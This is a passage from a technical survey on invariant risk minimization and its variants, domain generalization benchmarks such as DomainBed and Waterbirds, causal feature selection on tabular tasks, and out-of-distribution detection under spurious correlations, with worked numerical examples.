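| Best possible with shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM's failure is to be expected given these proportions. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes a linear classifier with one stable feature and one shortcut, both binary and noisy. Under regularized logistic regression, the classifier's predictions follow the shortcut alone whenever it is more accurate than the stable feature on average in training. Whether this does harm depends on the test data, since following color would be the better choice if it were still 85% accurate there.

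IRMv1's result depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that IRMv1's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. When they repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But choosing among the IRMv1 networks by their training objective gave one that did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0, which expresses no preference between the labels.

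### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked when IRM's solution is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. In their model, the label generates two groups of Gaussian features. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means of the d environmental features vary between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments.

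If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM with linear features succeeds when E is greater than d, apart from degenerate cases. When E is d or less, it generally fails because some combination of the environmental features has the same link to the label in every training environment. Suppose that two environmental features have averages of 3 and 1 for the positive class in one environment and 1 and 3 in another, with opposite signs for the negative class and the same variance throughout. Each feature's link to the label changes, but their sum has an average of 4 for the positive class in both environments. IRM can therefore use the sum without violating its condition, which lowers the training error. In a new environment with averages of −2 and −2, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with averages of 0 and 1 would have prevented IRM from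 using the sum, because its average there is 1 instead of 4.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet IRM's condition and have a lower error than the invariant predictor in each training environment where those features are informative enough. Photographs vary in lighting, background, camera angle and much else, so d is probably far larger than the handful of environments in most datasets.

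If the mixture is nonlinear, collecting more than d environments isn't enough. The proof constructs a predictor that uses only invariant features in regions around the training environments and all the features elsewhere. With many environmental features, nearly all the training data falls inside those regions, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all the data falls outside them, and the predictor behaves like an ERM predictor. If the environmental features then indicate the opposite class, its error rate can exceed 97%.

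This shows that a low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, but not that training a real network would produce such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the features in effect memorize them. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM and conclude that these methods need training environments that roughly cover the possible ones. This is discouraging, because ERM would probably do well with such data too.

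### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem in a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for color. The shape bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The color bit differs from the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the losses (half the squared error) with unlimited data and, for IRMv1, an infinitely large λ.

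| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM uses only shape, as intended, but IRMv1 relies on color even more than ERM does because its condition is weaker. IRM requires the prediction to equal the average label at every feature value, whereas IRMv1 only requires that multiplying all the predictions by one number wouldn't reduce the loss. A predictor can therefore meet IRMv1's condition while being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

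Adding more environments doesn't help here, because the slope is a linear function of the rate at which color disagrees with the label. A predictor with zero slope at two different rates therefore has zero slope at all of them. The constant 0, the predictor that uses only shape, and two predictors that use color all meet this condition. IRMv1 selects one of the two that use color because it has the lowest training loss.

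The practical harm is smaller than it looks from the table. ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, since shape is the more accurate feature in training, and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, so it lost the advantage it had on the original Colored MNIST but wasn't clearly worse.

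Exact invariance is also fragile with limited data. In a similar three-environment example, changing the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, left the constant 0 as the solution when λ was infinite. A moderate λ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

### Repairs

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the slope penalty with one on differences in loss. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

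Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, R_m)

On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only color has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while one that uses only shape has 25% in both. With error rates as the losses, the totals are 0.30 + 0.0025β for color and 0.50 for shape, so shape has the lower total once β exceeds 80.

V-REx also gives some protection against covariate shift, which IRM doesn't address. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in how often certain digits or shades appeared. V-REx beat IRMv1 on all of them. When the imbalance was severe, none of 340 random settings of IRMv1 did better than chance at test time, while 2% to 24% of the V-REx settings did.

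But V-REx doesn't distinguish a bad predictor from a noisy environment. In the X₁–X₂ example, the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20 because the noise in Y differs, whereas the pooled regression has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. V-REx therefore gives the pooled regression a lower loss at any β. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report poor results when the noise varies between environments.

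On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, again with settings tuned on the test environment. When settings were chosen on data from the training environments, V-REx, IRM and ERM all scored about 52%. That figure is an average over tests on each of the three environments, so it isn't comparable with ERM's 17.1%. The tie suggests that the choice of settings matters as much as the choice of penalty. Models that use color score higher on validation data from the training environments.

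IRM games, a 2020 method by Ahuja, Shanmugam and others, searches for an invariant predictor without the slope penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the system predicts with their average. Training adjusts one classifier at a time to reduce the loss in its own environment, until no such change helps. The classifiers needn't be linear. The method can't make up for missing environments, because a combination of features that is stable in all the training environments still looks invariant.

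Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failure to the form of its condition. With squared error, zero slope means that E[oY] = E[o²] in each environment, where o is the predictor's output. Both sides can change between environments, so the condition doesn't hold either one constant. They propose requiring E[oY] itself to be equal in all environments. In linear problems with enough varied environments, this removes every spurious feature. But the method assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment. The X₁–X₂ example violates this assumption. E[X₁Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the new condition would reject the causal predictor.

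### When the stable features are enough

IRM can also fail when the invariant features determine the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that most datasets labeled by people are like this, since an annotator can label a cow without looking at the pasture. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the labels are randomly flipped, so color provides information about the label that shape doesn't. In a variant where shape contained all the available information about the label, IRM did no better than ERM.

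To see why, code shape and color as +1 or −1 and let the label equal the shape. The score 2 × shape + color has the right sign for every image in every training environment, so it has no errors for IRM to correct. It also classifies new images correctly as long as color is +1 or −1. If a new camera produces a color value of −3, an image with shape +1 gets a score of −1 and the wrong label.

Their remedy adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the features keep. In practice, they penalize the variance of the output:

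Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope in e)² + γ Var(Φ) ]

Between two predictors with no training errors, the bottleneck favors the one that ignores color. On one synthetic problem of this kind with three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%. Adding the bottleneck to either method reduced its error rate to zero.

The bottleneck alone can't replace invariance. If the label depends on two stable features and a single spurious feature predicts it slightly better, compression favors the spurious feature. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining both penalties when nobody knows which situation applies. But the combination did worse than the bottleneck alone on a task based on COCO, a collection of photographs. All the methods failed on another synthetic problem with three environments.

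They also prove that no penalty can guarantee the right boundary when a new environment contains animals whose shapes fall in a gap between the two classes in the training data. Many boundaries fit the training data equally well, so no algorithm can determine which one is right in the gap. Their guarantees for classification therefore require the stable features to stay within the range seen in training, although the distribution of those features may change.

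### Why pixels are hard for causal methods

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of variables that might be causes, but an image provides only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues note that causation presumably happens between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels. An animal can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to its shape. Testing subsets would therefore be pointless even if a computer could test them all.

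Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables from such raw data. IRM is a modest version of this, since it looks only for features with a stable link to the label, not the whole causal model. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for invariant prediction assumed that the learner observes at least some of the relevant variables or has another source of information. When an unknown nonlinear function hides all of these variables, as in photographs, the solution is much less constrained.

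It is also often unclear whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Prediction is causal when the inputs cause the label and anticausal when the label causes the inputs. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with a tumor and 10% of those without. The tumor causes the shadow, so predicting the tumor from the X-ray is anticausal. At a hospital where half of the patients have tumors, a patient with a shadow has a 90% chance of having a tumor. At a hospital where 10% of the patients have tumors, the chance is 50%. The shadow is a good medical sign, but it fails IRM's condition because the average label for a given feature value differs between the hospitals.

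When people label photographs by looking at them, the image causes the label. P(y|x) is then stable for the whole image, as with the cow on the beach. In a dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one fictional student takes this view of most image classification. The other cites Bernhard Schölkopf, who treats handwritten digits as anticausal because the writer's intention comes before the pixels. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the intention causes the image and the image causes the annotation. The right one depends on whether the dataset records what the writer meant or what an annotator saw.

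This distinction affects how much IRM can help. If the label is an annotation, the whole image already meets IRM's condition in principle, and a flexible network trained with ERM on enough varied pictures should learn the right rule. Its mistakes on new backgrounds then come from gaps in the training data, which an invariance penalty doesn't fill. IRM can help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy, and only some features keep a stable link to it. Even then, someone has to collect data from environments that differ in the relevant features.

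## Whether invariant and causal methods generalize better in practice

Researchers usually test these methods by training on all but one domain and measuring accuracy on the one left out. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) has been surprisingly hard to beat on such tests.

### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalization used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first version had nine methods, including ERM, IRM and several that match features across domains, such as DANN, CORAL and MMD.

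DomainBed has seven datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain altered images of handwritten digits. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home, with 65 classes, and DomainNet, with 345, also vary the style of the pictures. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains photographs from four of the wildlife-camera locations in Beery and colleagues' data.

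Every method has settings to tune, and in real use there is no test-domain data to tune them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them:

1. Hold back some images from every training domain and choose the settings with the best accuracy on those. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
2. Hold back each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the missing domains. This assumes that all the domains come from a common population.
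3. Use images from the test domain itself. They call this the "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

The table gives average accuracies over the seven datasets for five of the methods.

| Method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on held-out training domains | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
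| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

The study trained 45,900 networks, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three procedures.

IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 1.8 points below ERM. As in the earlier tests on Colored MNIST, IRM's lead disappeared when the settings were chosen on the training domains.

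ERM also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which includes randomly cropping images and changing their colors. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a network that sees the same cow in many tints learns to ignore the tint. So ordinary training in DomainBed already includes some invariance, chosen by people who know that tint doesn't matter.

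### Natural shifts and larger models

One objection to DomainBed is that its tasks are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few cartoons. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark from Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, instead uses ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, including tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different years. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that accuracy still drops sharply under natural shifts, even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks.

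Newer methods have better reported results than ERM, but the comparison depends on how well ERM was trained. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averages 83.8% on PACS, CORAL 83.5% and IRM 81.1%, while the best newer method reaches 87.3%. ERM had already reached 85.7% in DomainBed in 2020, higher than the scores of two of the newer methods in the 2026 comparison.

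Pretraining has a much larger effect. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on the features of a large CLIP model averaged 98.59% accuracy on PACS. Telling the classifier which domain each image came from did not change that average, but it raised the smallest DINOv2 model's accuracy from 87.63% to 89.04%.

A score like 98.59% may be weak evidence of generalization to new domains, because CLIP's web training data probably contained many sketches and cartoons. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the same problem before CLIP. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of adapting a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet with labels, to Office-Home. Training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, while training the whole network gave 65.5%, so the accuracy came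 mostly from ImageNet rather than the training domains. On PACS sketches, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each test image and the name of its correct class before any fine-tuning. This similarity predicted whether a model would classify the image correctly after fine-tuning on other domains. Accuracy was close to perfect on the images with the highest similarities and could be almost zero on those with the lowest. The similarity predicted success much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking picture.

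Teterwak and colleagues used the similarities to divide five DomainBed datasets into images that CLIP had already learned well and images it hadn't. All the methods they tested did poorly on the second group, but specialized methods still beat ERM there by up to 10%, so specialized training can still help with large models. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that merging models trained on different domains improved on ERM's average of 74.3% by 4.7 points, though merging models is quite different from making their features invariant. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing a pretrained model's features to be invariant could erase useful ones, and proposes teaching the model to recognize domains as well.

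The same difficulty occurs with text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that use a language model's internal features to detect malicious prompts. Seven standard remedies, including DANN, changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, while the gap they were meant to close was 8.4 points on one of the models. The features that identified a prompt's dataset overlapped with those that identified malicious prompts, so removing the dataset features damaged the ones needed for detection.

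### Accuracy on the line

On many of these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate out of distribution. If acc_ID and acc_OOD are a model's two accuracies, there are constants a and ε such that every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD)| ≤ ε

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. When ε is small and a is positive, the models lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

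In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern shows a fault in the benchmarks, whereas many researchers took it as a sign that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice. Suppose one classifier uses an animal's shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere, while another uses the background and is right 90% of the time in training and 85% of the time in the test domain. The second classifier is more accurate in both domains, so a method that removed the background would lose five points on the test even though it worked as intended. The method could score higher only if the background classifier's test accuracy fell below 80%, which would reverse the two classifiers' ranking from training.

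Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would still score well at a second hospital that also takes many of its X-rays after treatment, but it would fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break the correlations in the training data. One could argue that if most real datasets show this pattern, spurious features usually stay useful and ERM is the sensible choice. That is reasonable if the goal is average accuracy in domains like those in the benchmarks, but it doesn't cover domains where the correlation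 breaks, or groups of inputs whose low accuracy is hidden by the average.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, recorded which test images each one classified correctly, and searched for the subset of images on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were most negatively correlated. They then checked the correlation on models they hadn't used in the search.

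On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation across models was 0.86 for all the images but −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of them. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 for all the images but −0.77 for a subset of up to 1,000, or about 16% of them. On PACS, the subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the images, so the problem varies a lot between datasets.

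A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but the check on separate models makes chance an unlikely explanation for subsets this large. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations either, because the images that models most often misclassified showed only a weak correlation. The Terra Incognita subset included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, while the excluded images tended to show bobcats in the center of the frame in daylight. This is consistent with the models relying on daylight, though a correlation across models can't show which feature was responsible.

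Mislabeled training data can also reverse the usual positive relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds this reversal on Colored MNIST and on satellite images when networks fit noisy labels exactly. Stopping training early restored the positive relationship on the satellite images.

### Causal features on sixteen tabular tasks

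Tabular data about people, unlike pixels, contains variables that might be causes, so it allows a more direct test of causal predictors. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks that use such data, including predicting diabetes, income, unemployment and hospital readmission, and used existing research to sort each task's features.

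The diabetes task has 25 features, and its domains are defined by race. Nastl and Hardt labeled four features "causal": sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features adds others, such as obesity and diet, that may affect diabetes but may also be affected by it. Six more features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably anticausal.

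They trained about 42,000 models, from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, within the margin of error. The wider causal set also did at least as well as the narrow one. Causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger with the narrow causal set than with all the features.

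Adding anticausal features to causal ones raised out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had anticausal features. This is surprising because IRM and invariant causal prediction (ICP) are meant to discard such features when their link to the label varies. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied ICP to six tasks, and it returned causes in only one.

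The causal features contain little information about the label, which explains part of the result. Two of the hospital tasks have 7,491 features, only five of which count as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using the narrow causal set mostly predicted the more common label for everyone, which can make a model perfectly stable but useless. The comparison fairly tests the advice to use only causal features, but it doesn't separate the effect of causality from the effect of having less information.

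To check whether misjudging which features are causal could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Accuracy improved when they removed the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

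They say their findings are consistent with causal theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like this. They note that causal effects can themselves vary from place to place, citing evidence that smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reexamined Nastl and Hardt's measurements for three tasks where the causal features had underperformed by the most. Many features labeled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest concept shifts between domains. Many non-causal features hardly shifted, so it isn't surprising that a model using them did better.

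They also constructed a case in which the causal predictor wins:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and the sign s is +1 in training but can be −1 in testing. Suppose r is a single feature with variance 1, independent of x, with b = 1 and noise of variance 1. A regression on x alone has an error of 2 whether s is +1 or −1. A regression on both features has an error of 1 if s stays at +1 and 5 if it changes to −1.

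The example demonstrates the benefit of using stable features, whether or not they are causes. Since r appears in the equation that generates y, a structural causal model would treat r as a direct cause of y, but one whose effect changes sign.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the shifting features or lacked data on other variables that affect both those features and the label. A third explanation is possible, because in theory the label's relationship to its direct causes is stable only when all of them are considered together. If education and age both affect income, the link between education and income can change because educated people are younger in one domain than in another.

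These explanations defend the theory but make it harder to use. Someone choosing features has to know which ones will stay stable in the new domain, and can't determine that from a list of plausible causes.

### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the results to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the label. In data on food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives the benefit. When a confounder changes between environments, the relationship between the recorded features and the label can change too, so there may be no invariant predictor.

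Suppose that, within any school, each extra hour of study raises a student's score by one point. Students average 2 hours and 70 points at a school with an easy course, and 12 hours and 60 points at a school with a hard one. If hours vary within each school with a variance of 1, a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of about -0.9 points per hour. The regression then predicts a score of about 64 for a student who studies 8 hours at a third school, where the averages are 7 hours and 65 points, but the correct prediction is 66.

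A model that also receives each school's average hours can learn both patterns. It predicts 65 for the third school as a whole and adds a point for the student's extra hour. Reddy and colleagues show a similar improvement in a simulation where IRM, V-REx and a method that minimizes the worst environment's loss all learned the wrong direction. Unlike DANN, which tries to remove information about the environment, this approach uses it. It also needs either a batch of unlabeled data from the new environment, which domain generalization normally rules out, or a recorded proxy for the confounder, such as a rating of the course's difficulty.

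Extra features may help because a non-causal feature can carry information about the confounder. On eight real tabular datasets, the average out-of-domain accuracy of XGBoost, a decision-tree method, was 69.9% with the causal features and 77.0% with all features. IRM reached 64.9% with all features. These averages come from five random settings for each method, which probably hurts IRM more than XGBoost. A neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%), so adding features doesn't help every model.

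The general theory in the paper is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues argue that, with a hidden confounder, the features' information about the label equals the information they provide within each environment. In the school example, however, a student's hours also help predict the score by indicating which school the student attends. There is also a problem with their measurements, because their estimate of concept shift is close to 2 on seven of the eight datasets, but this quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

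### From tables to images

Nastl and Hardt leave open whether their tabular results extend to other kinds of data, such as images. They mention promising results for a causal method on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with added spurious features.

There is also reason to expect that ignoring some clues will reduce accuracy more in predicting diabetes than in classifying animals. Education and marital status leave most of the variation in diabetes unexplained, so a model that uses only those two loses a lot of accuracy. An animal's shape is usually enough to identify it, so a classifier that ignores the background loses little. It loses more when the animal is blurred or half hidden, because the background may then be the best evidence available.

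### Waterbirds and the last layer

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether a classifier relies on backgrounds. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because average accuracy can be high even if the classifier mislabels most waterbirds on land.

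Spurious-correlation tests such as Waterbirds pose a different problem from PACS. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains that the style of a picture in a typical domain generalization benchmark doesn't predict its class, whereas in a spurious-correlation test a model can get high training accuracy from the background alone. But Waterbirds has no unseen domain, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out. All four combinations of bird type and background occur in training, although two are rare.

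ERM does poorly on the rare combinations largely because of the network's last layer. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that an ERM network's features still contained the information needed to recognize the birds. They kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and did about as well as more complex methods that train the whole network.

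For example, suppose the features include one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes 1 × bird + 2 × background, a waterbird on land scores −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set, the background doesn't predict the label, so retraining the last layer brings the background's weight close to zero. The same waterbird then scores about +1, and the network classifies it correctly.

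Unlike ERM, retraining the last layer requires images of the rare combinations and a way to identify them. It also can't restore information that the features have lost, as often happened with the tissue images from unseen hospitals that Galstyan and colleagues studied.

### Which shifts favor which method

ERM with good pretraining is the best default when the new domain changes the style or the mix of inputs but leaves most correlations intact. PACS, Office-Home and most of the tabular tasks seem to involve this kind of shift. Variety in the pretraining data matters here, and *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that it is critical to CLIP's success on new domains.

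Methods that remove spurious features start to outperform methods that keep them when a spurious correlation weakens greatly or reverses. In the earlier example with X₁ as the cause of Y and X₂ as its effect, the regression on both inputs remains better than the causal one until the effect of Y on X₂ falls from 1 to about 0.3. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which tested artificial shifts in medical data, specialized methods beat ERM significantly only when the spurious correlation was extreme in training and reversed in the test data. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the spurious feature.

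If the features are good but the classifier weighs them badly, as on Waterbirds, a small balanced set of labeled images is probably more useful than an invariance penalty. If a hidden confounder changes the relationship between the features and the label, removing information about the environment can make predictions worse, and it is more useful to collect data that reveals what has changed.

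## Ignoring harmless shifts while detecting new objects

A classifier trained on cars in sunshine should still label a car in snow "car". If a deer appears and the classifier has no deer class, a detector should flag it. Training features to ignore the weather helps the classifier recognize the car in snow, but it can make the deer harder to detect, because a feature-based detector can use only the differences that the features preserve.

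### What matched features hide

If a network's features have exactly the same distribution before and after a shift, any score computed from those features, including logit scores such as energy, has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the shift. This is because the score also has the same distribution before and after the shift. If we independently draw one random input from before the shift and one from after it, either is equally likely to have the higher score, and AUROC counts ties as half.

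When the match is imperfect, the limit depends on the total variation distance d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two feature distributions give to any one set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) covers any two distributions and any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

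The limit is 0.595 for d = 0.1 and 0.875 for d = 0.5. It follows from a simpler fact given in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025). At any threshold, the shares of ID and OOD inputs that a detector accepts can differ by at most d. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must therefore accept at least 85% of OOD inputs if d = 0.1, and at least 45% if d = 0.5.

These limits apply to single inputs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows when a detector examines many independent samples together. If some feature is present in 50% of old images and 60% of new ones, one image reveals little. Among 1,000 images, the expected counts are 500 and 600, with a standard deviation of only about 16. But if the features have exactly the same distribution in old and new images, d is 0 for a batch of any size.

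Failing to detect snow is desirable if the classifier still recognizes cars in it, but dangerous if the snow also breaks the classifier. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, perfectly matching the source and target feature distributions led a classifier with no source errors to mislabel every target input, and no score computed from the matched features could have detected the shift. Concept shift can also break a predictor without changing its inputs. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) attributes some concept shift to changes in causes that the predictor doesn't observe. For example, a model that predicts stopping distance from speed alone will be wrong on ice.

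*TrustLoRA* (2025) therefore targets failure detection instead. As in the risk-coverage measures, accepting a new object or a misclassified input counts as an error, so the system should accept a snowy car classified as a car but reject one classified as a truck. This is probably a better target for a safety monitor, but it is harder to meet because the monitor has to judge whether the classifier is right.

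Matching doesn't reliably make a detector ignore harmless shifts either. Methods such as DANN match features only across the domains they train on. A network trained to ignore rain and fog may still produce unusual features in snow, and the detector may then flag every snowy car. If the unlabelled target images include deer, matching would also push the deer's features toward those of known classes.

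### New objects on familiar backgrounds

A detector can also miss a new object because its background is familiar. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the birds appeared on their usual background. They then applied the energy score to land and water scenes without waterbirds or landbirds, and to unrelated pictures such as house numbers.

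| Training birds on their usual background | FPR95, land and water scenes | FPR95, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird", which suggests that they used water as evidence of a waterbird. But FPR95 on the scenes was already 59.9% when the background gave no information about the bird. So part of the difficulty is that the training images included such backgrounds, whether or not they helped to predict the label. The results for the scenes also had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points over four runs, so the evidence for the gap between the two kinds of picture is stronger than the evidence for the increase from 59.9% to 74.4%.

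Changing the score helped mostly with the unrelated pictures. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0.8% on those pictures but 69.4% on the scenes, so a benchmark without the scenes would have made the problem look solved.

Training for invariance hardly helped on the same task. IRM, DANN and three related methods had FPR95s between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

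Ming, Yin and Li also show that a classifier can satisfy IRM's condition in every training environment and still be confident about a scene without a bird. In the earlier example of too few environments, the sum of two background features averaged 4 for one class and −4 for the other in both environments. Suppose these classes are waterbirds and landbirds, that they are equally common, and that each feature varies independently with variance 1. For a picture with no evidence from a bird, the log-odds of "waterbird" are then four times the sum, so a sum of 1 gives a probability of 98%. A classifier that used only the bird's own features would give 50%, and a confidence score could flag the picture.

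Real pictures often contain several such clues. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the tests to cases where both the background and a co-occurring object are misleading.

### Full-spectrum detection

In full-spectrum detection, the detector must accept shifted images of known classes and reject images of new classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by adding three sets of images to the usual ID test set: corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles, and newly collected photographs. They left the OOD sets unchanged.

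The near-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662. The best score was 0.697, from applying SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored template for each class, to a network trained with AugMix.

These figures suggest that the detectors often flag a change of style as a new object. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% on the standard ID images to 54% on the enlarged set. The detectors were therefore supposed to accept many images that the classifier mislabelled, even though flagging those images would count as a success in failure detection.

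*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that full-spectrum tests don't match the styles of ID and OOD images. For instance, a dog, which is a known class, may appear in a painting, while new objects appear mostly in ordinary photographs. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, uses the same styles for both groups, which makes it easier to separate the effect of style from that of a new class.

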